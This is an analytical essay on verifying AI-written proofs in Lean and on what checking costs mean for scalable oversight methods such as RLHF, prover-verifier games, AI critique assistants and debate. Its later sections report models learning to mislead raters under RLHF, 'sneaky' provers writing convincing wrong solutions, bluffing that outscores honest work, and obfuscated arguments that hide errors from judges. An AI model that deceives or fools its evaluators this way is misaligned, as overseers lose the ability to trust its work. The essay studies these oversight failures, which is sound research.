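| Length in Isabelle | 1,938 lines | 2,071 lines |
| Rounds of translation | 2 | 3 |

The $140 would pay for about three hours of a referee's time. Nobody on the team wrote Isabelle code, but they had to read the results, and the AI-written proof needed more of their feedback. In its first translation, the main theorems were about an abstract setting and didn't mention the algorithm's output. The translation was also presented as covering every order in which the algorithm might process the labels, but it fixed one order. The reviewers pointed this out repeatedly, but the final version still has the problem. The human-written proof was easier to compare with its translation because its author had written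 it in a more formal style, with translation in mind.

Isabelle accepted these versions because every inference in them was valid. The reviewers relied on it to check the logic and spent their time comparing the formal theorems and definitions with the prose.

Larger proofs cost more. The Isabelle translations cost about seven cents a line. At that rate, Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem would have cost around $900,000. This estimate is rough because models differ in price and in how much they write. For OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, formalising and checking added about a fifth to the running time. But according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), mathematicians still had to finish checking in September whether the Lean statement matched the claimed theorem.

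Some mathematicians now publish a formal proof before a readable one. A September post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes Lean as a time-stamp that lets people claim a theorem before they have written it up for others to follow. Tristan Buckmaster held back one of his results on fluid equations because its Lean verification wasn't finished.

### Lean proofs in OpenAI's October release

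In OpenAI's October release, about 42% of the main results (roughly 155 of 370) have a Lean version. For the other 215 or so, readers have only the prose.

All three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs, but this is weak evidence for Lean. The same sign error led to all three withdrawals, so they count as one failure. Since 58% of the main results have no Lean version, a single failure was more likely than not to be among them. The better argument for Lean is that it would have rejected a step that depended on the wrong sign.

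A Lean proof written by an AI system can be hard for people to learn from. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written Lean proofs with Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Mathematicians often state an intermediate claim so they can prove it once and use it several times, which shortens the whole proof. In OpenAI's library, 40% of the proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib. The extra claims don't make a proof less valid, but they make its main idea harder to find.

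### What Lean leaves people to check

The statement audit covers what Lean does not check, such as whether `Even` has its usual meaning in the even-number theorem. Suppose a file defines a number as even if it is twice some fraction, instead of using the library's definition. Then 3 is even, because it is twice 3/2. Lean would accept a proof that every whole number is even, and the statement would look ordinary to anyone who didn't look up the definition.

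The website PostQuantum describes a project that advertised a Lean proof of P = NP in June 2026. The first version defined its main proposition as "True". A later version replaced this with an axiom that had no formal connection to P or NP.

Careful authors make subtler mistakes, such as stating a weaker theorem than they intended. El Louadi and Kallel give an example from Thomas Hales's work on the Kepler conjecture, which says that equal balls can fill at most π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Inside a large sphere of radius *r*, the fraction can be slightly higher because of edge effects, so the theorem allows an extra *c*/*r*. The intended theorem has one constant *c* that works for every packing, but Hales's version allowed a different *c* for each. The usual form of the conjecture still follows, because *c*/*r* approaches zero for each packing as the sphere grows. But a program that checks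 inferences can't detect that the theorem is weaker than the intended one.

OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 show how much of this work a research-level theorem can involve. To help the auditors, OpenAI put the statements into separate files, together about 1/379 the size of the proofs, left no unproved steps, and set up checks by a second, independent program. But the files still contain 38 theorem statements and 218 definitions of their own. Two of the results needed only three definitions each, while the one on spherical codes needed 60.

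Another result concerns the closest vector problem, which is to find the point of a regular grid nearest to a given target. Some modern cryptography relies on this being hard. The statement file has 40 definitions of its own, including those of a computer and the class NP, and the hardness theorem has its intended meaning only if those definitions are correct.

OpenAI lists the whole collection in its records as "agent-reviewed", so an AI system apparently audited the statements. As with ProofCouncil's critic, that system may have shared the author's misreadings. El Louadi and Kallel acknowledge that people at OpenAI may also have read the statements without recording it.

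El Louadi and Kallel believe that no program can ever check whether a formal statement matches an informal question. The program would need a formal version of the question, and someone would have to judge whether that version was faithful. This argument shows that human judgment is needed somewhere, but not that every theorem needs an audit from scratch. If a statement uses only definitions from Mathlib, other people have already judged most of it. El Louadi and Kallel themselves recommend using library definitions wherever they exist.

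### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

One of the August results is a claimed counterexample to Alain Connes's rigidity conjecture. Mathematicians can build an algebra from any group, which is a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Different groups can produce the same algebra, but according to the conjecture, this can't happen if the groups satisfy two conditions. One condition is roughly that no operation except the identity comes close to commuting with all the others. A counterexample requires two different groups that satisfy both conditions and produce the same algebra.

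Within a day of the announcement, a critique claimed that OpenAI's groups fail the commuting condition. A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rejected this, and others found an apparent mistake in the critique's group theory. People then noticed that the critique seemed to be machine-generated and that its author's institution seemed to exist only as a website. AI systems from other laboratories produced two more counterexamples. Some people asked language models which side was right. When El Louadi and Kallel examined the files on August 28, the dispute was still open. They knew of no specialist who had read the 223-line statement and publicly explained what it means.

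El Louadi and Kallel conclude that the formal proof failed to settle the dispute and may have prolonged it, but their own account supports a narrower conclusion. According to the critique, OpenAI's lemmas don't apply to the groups OpenAI constructed. Lean checks whether each lemma applies, and El Louadi and Kallel confirm that the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If the other definitions are also right, groups of the required kind exist, even if the prose describes them badly.

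Anyone who doubts the result should therefore look at those other definitions. El Louadi and Kallel point out that the file's version of the second condition covers only a restricted class of spaces. A specialist has to decide whether the restriction matters.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The audit of Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis went much more smoothly. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong, but that Alpöge is a serious number theorist. He posted only the Lean code and a four-page note.

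Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* ("Proof of the Riemann hypothesis completed with Claude, Lean verification finished") describes in detail the checks by a mathematician named Sutherland, presumably Andrew Sutherland of MIT. He compiled all 175,187 files without errors, then ran the proof through three checkers other than Lean's own. One accepted it in about 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes. The third reached a limit on computing steps in five files, and accepted those too after he raised the limit.

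Sutherland also audited the statement, confirming that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib defines it and uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. He then checked whether the proof could be used to derive other statements equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a sensible test because a wrong definition would probably fail to give these known consequences.

The Lean and Mathlib communities endorsed the proof on November 21. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that they, too, confirmed that the statement matches the original hypothesis. Lean's developers have an interest in its success, but Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks independently and found no errors. The archive also claims a more general theorem about related functions, but MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent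 checks* (2026) describes the endorsement as covering the classical hypothesis.

Alpöge and Claude had worked on the proof for about six weeks, and other people confirmed it within days, so checking clearly took less time than producing, even though nobody could read the proof. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case for an audit. It can be stated in one sentence: apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2. Mathlib already contained the definitions, and the problem is so famous that qualified people wanted to look at it immediately. The statement about Connes's conjecture has 22 definitions of its own and far fewer potential readers.

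The Clay Mathematics Institute will take longer to decide on its prize, because it requires publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers an award. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) notes that on November 25, the proof still lacked a complete explanation for human readers. Alpöge admits he doesn't understand all of its arguments.

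### Less reading for rarer readers

A formal proof leaves much less to read. El Louadi and Kallel think the right person could read the 223 lines on Connes's conjecture in an afternoon, though it would take days to be sure that the definitions together express what Connes meant. Three days would cost about $1,080 in wages at $45 an hour. Reading the 166 pages of the Navier–Stokes proof would cost roughly $7,500, even at the pace of First Proof's referees.

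But the right person has to be an expert on the algebras in question and also read Lean fluently, and very few people can do both. Two people could perhaps share the work, with a Lean programmer explaining each definition to a specialist, but the specialist would then have to trust the explanation. An AI system could explain the definitions for less money, but if it explained one incorrectly, the specialist might approve a definition that differs from the one in the file.

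The work is also less rewarding than refereeing. Someone who reads a proof learns how it works, and usually notices along the way if the statement makes no sense. An auditor has to look for such problems deliberately and learns little about the proof. El Louadi and Kallel want journals to name and credit auditors, and to pay them where possible. They also suggest four levels of assurance:

1. A program has checked the proof.
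2. The authors have also put the statements into separate files for auditors.
3. A named expert has audited the statement.
4. Someone has also published an argument that the formal statement matches the informal one.

They place OpenAI's August results at level 2. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis arguably reached level 3 within days.

Authors can also have people read the prose. In August, Anthropic announced a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which raised from 41.6% to 67.2% the share of zeros proven to lie where the hypothesis puts them. Two of its mathematicians validated Claude's paper and wrote a short version of the proof for experts, while Claude produced a formal proof. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, an independent proof by a different method has since given the same bound.

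## What the cost means for oversight that relies on checking

AI companies train and supervise their systems partly by having people judge the output. Judging gets harder as the systems take on work the judges couldn't do themselves. Many methods for supervising such work, known as scalable oversight, assume that judging work is easier than doing it. Proofs are a good test of this assumption because a proof should contain everything a judge needs, and specialists usually eventually agree on whether it is right.

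### The assumption and its critics

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed that people teach AI systems by judging results instead of showing them what to do. They assumed that for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior", where "easier" could mean requiring less labour or fewer insights. To support this assumption, they cited the common belief that P and NP differ.

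They also named an exception, which is that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question is as hard as answering it, because the judge has to know which answer is right. They thought the advantage returns once the user asks for an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to judge than to produce. A proof is such an explanation. When someone asks whether a conjecture is true, a bare "yes" takes no work to produce, and the proof gives them a reason to believe it.

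Jan Leike later applied the assumption to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In his 2022 essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, he proposed that AI systems do most of this research while people evaluate it. He pointed to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, where authors spend over 1,000 hours on a paper and four reviewers spend a total of about 12 hours reviewing it. Reviewing committees nevertheless agree on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions.

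The agreement between committees is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees can agree on a paper that is wrong. The 1,000 hours are also how long human authors need. First Proof's referees also had about 12 hours for each solution, but ChatGPT had written each one in 39 minutes on average.

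John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, denies that verification is generally easier than generation. He argues that the intuition comes from problems in NP, which are by definition those with solutions that are easy to verify. As a counterexample, he points out that it is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it stops. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he attributes much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, to this question. If checking is generally easy, people can safely delegate work they don't know how to do.

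Defenders of the assumption reply that a user can reject a program that might run forever, just as a referee can reject a paper at an unsupported step. The user can then ask for a program that obviously stops, or for a proof that the original does. Wentworth finds this less reassuring if the author wants to fool the checker, because such an author will look for faults that the checker tends to miss.

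Defenders of this kind of oversight answer that a fault is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, so other AI systems can search for faults. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike makes this argument about software bugs. The approach works well for rejecting bad proofs, but someone who wants to rely on a proof needs to know that it has no fatal fault, and confirming faults one at a time never establishes that.

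On most of First Proof's problems, the assumption held in the sense Leike and colleagues intended, because people took longer to find a proof than to check one. But the assumption compares only the time a person needs to find a proof with the time a person needs to check one, and doesn't account for how much the AI system produces.

### People's ratings as a training signal

The simplest form of oversight is to ask people what they think of an answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of a model's answers. The developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then train the first model to get high predicted ratings. Rating a research-level proof takes about 1.5 referee-days if the rating is to reflect whether the proof is correct.

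According to Leike's essay, OpenAI used about 50,000 comparisons between answers to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. If each comparison meant checking two research-level proofs, the full set would take 150,000 referee-days, or about 680 years of one person's work. At $45 an hour, the wages would be $54 million. A large AI company could afford that, but it couldn't find enough specialists, so it would be tempted to settle for quicker ratings.

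In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when raters have little time. They trained small language models to answer two-choice questions about long passages, arguing for each answer, and to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether the output they were judging came from before or after RLHF.

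For the passages, the researchers tried one reward based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another based on chatbot users' general preferences. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests themselves. The real standard for correctness was about 34 tests per problem.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
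|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Passages, chatbot users' preferences | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

After training, the models barely improved at either task, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tested them a little more, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

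The models had learned to give better-sounding reasons for wrong answers. They invented statistics and picked out misleading quotations, and they contradicted themselves less often. Their wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

The models in this experiment are long out of date, and a specialist with several hours is a better judge than a reader with three minutes. Still, the errors resemble some in First Proof's June round, where ChatGPT supported the hardest step of a proof with a theorem that the cited paper didn't contain. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether ChatGPT learned to do this from human ratings.

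Training can arguably tolerate mistakes by referees as long as their judgments are right on average. If referees misjudge one proof in ten at random, correct proofs still receive much higher rewards on average than wrong ones. Training becomes unreliable when the referees' mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn.

Suppose a model can solve a hard problem 10% of the time, while a confident bluff gets past the raters 30% of the time. If every approved proof earns one point, bluffing earns three times as many points as honest work. Under First Proof's October scoring, a bad proof could lose a point. A bluff would then earn 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, while a model that submitted only its correct proofs would earn 0.1. But bluffing would again earn more than honest work if more than 55% of bluffs got through, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved 65% and 70% of the wrong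 answers about passages after RLHF.

### Labelling 1,000 proofs

Suppose a company wants to know which of 1,000 research-level proofs are correct, either to train a model or to test an AI verifier. At 1.5 referee-days each, checking them all takes 1,500 referee-days, which is almost seven years of work for one person, or 25 meetings the size of First Proof's. The wages come to $540,000, whereas generating the proofs costs $3,600 at GPT-6 Astra's October price of $3.60 each.

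The company could instead have referees audit a random tenth. The table assumes that 17 of 39 proofs are correct, as in First Proof's June round, and that referees make no mistakes.

| | Label all 1,000 | Audit 100 at random |
|---|---|---|
| Referee-days | 1,500 | 150 |
| Wages | $540,000 | $54,000 |
| Wrong proofs found | 564 | About 56 |
| Wrong proofs not found | 0 | About 508 |

The audit saves 1,350 days and estimates the success rate to within about nine percentage points. It doesn't show whether any particular proof among the other 900 is correct, and it is poor at catching rare problems. If one proof in the batch contains a deliberately hidden error, the audit misses it 90% of the time. If ten do, it misses all ten about 35% of the time.

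An AI verifier could label the remaining 900. If it accepted a third of the wrong proofs and rejected a sixth of the correct ones, as ProofCouncil's critic did in June, it would mislabel about 235 of the 900.

For training, the company can instead use the audit to correct the reward. Every proof is first rewarded with the verifier's verdict, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. If a referee audits the proof, the company adds ten times the referee's verdict minus the verifier's. A wrong proof that the verifier accepts therefore earns 1 if nobody audits it and 1 − 10 = −9 if a referee does. Since the chance of an audit is one in ten, its average reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0, which is what a wrong proof should earn.

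So a company can get a signal that is right on average for a tenth of the price, provided the referees' verdicts are sound. But an audit can push a single reward as low as −9, or as high as 10 if the verifier rejected a correct proof, so the model needs more examples to learn the same thing. The method also doesn't help a mathematician who wants to use one of the 900 unaudited theorems.

### Asking for a clearer proof

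A checker who can't spare 1.5 days can demand a proof that takes less time to read. At the October price, ten rewrites by Astra would cost $36, which is less than a referee's hourly wage, so they would save money if they saved the referee an hour. The rewrite doesn't have to be faithful to the original, as long as the new proof is correct and the referee checks it.

A text can become more convincing without becoming easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried to train models from the GPT-4 family to write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems that were easier to check. They began by observing that when they rewarded a model only for correct final answers, it got better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible.

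Their alternative is a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. In each round:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples whose answers the researchers know.
2. The prover practises two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As a "sneaky" prover, it earns one for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
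3. The new solutions, good and bad, go into the examples from which the next round's verifier learns.

A sneaky solution from a late round shows the kind of error the verifier has to catch. In the problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400 square feet. The solution adds up the areas correctly but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. This raises the number of gallons from three to four and each flatmate's share from $75 to $100. Every other step is fine, and a hurried reader could easily miss the error in the division.

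Kirchner and colleagues then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. They tested 75 people, excluded four who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 verdicts. OpenAI reported that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from a model trained only for correct answers as when judging less optimised ones. As training in the game went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these were as easy to judge as the solutions the model wrote before training, and more of them were correct.

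Solutions from a model trained to make them easy to check were correct less often than those from a model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They also report that people found the sneaky solutions, which were wrong but written to convince, harder to judge as training went on. That result comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the training rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected it.

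The game worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with equal power, the verifier didn't become harder to fool. The last result is a concern for systems in which a model checks its own proofs, although Kirchner and colleagues say that badly chosen training settings may explain it.

The legibility tax may have been overstated because the same text had to both find the answer and explain it. Kim and Lee (2026) separate these tasks in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first train a solver to be as accurate as possible, then train a "translator" to turn its finished solution into a form that a weaker system can check. Mathematicians already divide the work this way when they write a short, readable version of an AI proof.

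The game is harder to play with research-level proofs. A program can sort solutions to grade-school problems into right and wrong by their numerical answers, but a proof has no such answer to check, so the company would need the expensive labels from the last example. Formal proofs could supply some of those labels, but only if the prose follows the same argument. The paper on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result reportedly doesn't follow the argument in its formal proof.

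Requiring clarity also rules out some correct proofs. A reader who rejected every solution with a negative exposition score would have rejected at least two of ProofCouncil's nine correct solutions in October.

### Assistants that look for flaws

People can also use AI to help them judge. In recursive reward modeling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, developers first train an AI system on a task simple enough for people to judge. That system then helps people judge a more capable system on a harder task, and so on. In one of their examples, AI reviewers help people evaluate papers written by an AI system. One reviewer might check the experiments and another whether the results are new.

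For a proof, assistants could look up citations, test lemmas on small cases and point out weak steps. The human judge would then decide whether each objection is right. OpenAI reported an encouraging early experiment in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022). People found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's criticism. Leike puts the increase at 50%, and notes that this task isn't hard for people.

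Help of this kind saves time mainly on wrong proofs. If an assistant found the fatal flaw in each of the 564 wrong proofs among the 1,000, and a referee could confirm each flaw in an hour, the wrong proofs would take about 70 days. But the assistant would have no flaws to point out in the 436 correct proofs, so if referees still read those in full, they would need another 654 days. The total time would fall from 1,500 days to about 725.

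If 90% of the proofs were correct, the same assistant would save referees only about 9% of their time. To save more, they would have to treat a proof as probably correct when the assistant finds no error. They would then be relying on it to miss few errors, and the AI verifiers tested so far have missed some serious ones in research-level proofs.

Leike and colleagues left open whether one assistant's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next system it helps to train. They also warned that if the assistants neglect one aspect of the work, the new system may handle that aspect in any way. ProofCouncil's critic showed this kind of neglect when it missed that two answers solved an easier problem than the one asked.

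In their example of AI researchers, Leike and colleagues also assume more of peer review than mathematicians do. They say that assessing a research result is often much easier than producing it and that reviewers do it routinely. Referees in mathematics rarely read a whole proof line by line, so an AI system trained to satisfy them would learn to write good outlines.

### Debate about a single step

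*AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes another way to save a human judge's time. Two AI systems argue opposite sides, and the judge decides who won. For a proof, one system defends the argument and the other tries to show where it fails. The judge only has to settle the point on which the two systems end up disagreeing.

Suppose a full argument has 10,000 elementary steps. The author summarises it in ten claims, and the opponent disputes one. The author breaks that claim into ten smaller ones, the opponent disputes one of those, and they continue until the dispute is about a single step. After four rounds, the judge has seen 40 statements and has to decide whether one of them is correct. Irving and his coauthors showed that if both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains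 all of NP and probably much more.

Unlike an assistant, a debate can save time on correct proofs too. If an opponent strong enough to find any flaw fails to win, that is good evidence that the proof has none. If each debate took the judge an hour, judging all 1,000 proofs would take 125 eight-hour days.

Debate would work well for Solution 5C from First Proof's June round. An opponent could point out that the solution dropped the word "almost" from a cited theorem, and a judge who knows the field could confirm this by opening the cited paper. Solution 8A would be harder to judge, because its referees believed its unsupported claim about matroids and discussed whether to reject the solution. A rule requiring the author to prove any disputed claim would have settled that question.

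But the opponent has to find the flaw first. GPT-5.5 Pro rated 8A as needing only minor revisions until it had access to a correct proof, so if it had been the opponent in a debate, the judge might have accepted the solution.

Even a strong opponent can lose if the author hides an error well enough, in what researchers call an obfuscated argument. Let *N* be the product of two large primes, and suppose the author falsely claims that *N* is prime. The author splits the possible divisors up to the square root of *N* into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no divisor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. The opponent can quickly show that *N* isn't prime with a standard test, but if the debate requires it to name the false claim, it has to find a factor, which may take longer than anyone can wait.

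Leike replies that people can understand the standard test and accept it as evidence. He would reject work that rests on a claim no such test can settle, even if the claim might be true. This is the same rule of rejecting at the gap, so some correct results are again lost.

Later versions of debate are designed to reduce the computing the honest side needs. In doubly-efficient debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2023, the honest side can win with a manageable amount of computing even if the dishonest side uses vastly more, and the judge answers only a small, fixed number of questions. The guarantee covers problems that a person could in principle settle by following a procedure short enough for the honest system to carry out in full.

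The same three researchers designed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to handle obfuscated arguments. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, so it doesn't have to identify the false one. The prover then picks a claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low. In the example, an honest estimator could give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%.

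This protocol works only if small changes in the probabilities wouldn't change the conclusion. The example fails that condition, because *N* probably has a divisor if each range is 99.9% likely to contain none, but is prime if the figure is 100%. Long proofs seem to have the same weakness. If each of 200 steps is 99.5% likely to be right, independently of the others, the whole proof has only a 37% chance of being right. The author would need an argument that doesn't depend on every step being right, and mathematicians rarely write those.

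Experiments with debate have given mixed results. Kirchner and colleagues mention one in which debates between people didn't help judges who had little time, and others in which debate made judges more accurate. Most of these experiments used questions about a story that only the debaters had read, so a debater could win by quoting it. In a dispute over a proof, the judge can read the whole text but may still not understand it.

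### Work without a proof checker

Mathematicians who don't trust a prose proof can ask for a formal one. Leike cites a system that writes formal proofs as an example of AI that is both fairly safe and useful for alignment research. Most of the work that people want to delegate to AI has no formal equivalent. For example, no program can check an argument that a new AI system will behave well, and nobody knows how to write that claim in Lean.

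Other fields have tests of their own. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, while anyone can quickly check whether it works. But using the site doesn't show whether the code is secure. Leike warns that if people suspect an AI system of hiding something harmful in its code, they can't safely run the code to find out, and may find it easier to rewrite it themselves. The theoretical computer scientist who gave up on a seven-page AI proof also decided it was easier to write a new one, even though the AI's proof was probably not written to deceive.

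Evaluation can be a problem even when nobody suspects deception. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith first looks at how people would evaluate AI systems that aren't working against them. The First Proof referees had to deal with many errors that can be explained without bad intentions. They also had advantages that evaluators of alignment research would lack, including short texts, human solutions to compare with and a shared idea of what a correct answer looks like.

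In one respect, proofs are harder to evaluate than other work, because one bad step can ruin a proof. A report with one bad paragraph may still be useful, and a program with a small bug may run for years. When some errors are tolerable, people can check a sample and accept the rest. Sampling isn't enough when a single failure would be a disaster, as it might be in research that decides how to build the next generation of AI systems.

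Leike's rule for such research is to discard whatever people can't rigorously evaluate. He thinks the waste is acceptable because an AI system that does alignment research doesn't have to compete in a market with less careful systems. If a company followed his rule and referees could check only 100 of 1,000 proofs, it would discard the other 900, including nearly 400 correct ones at June's success rate.
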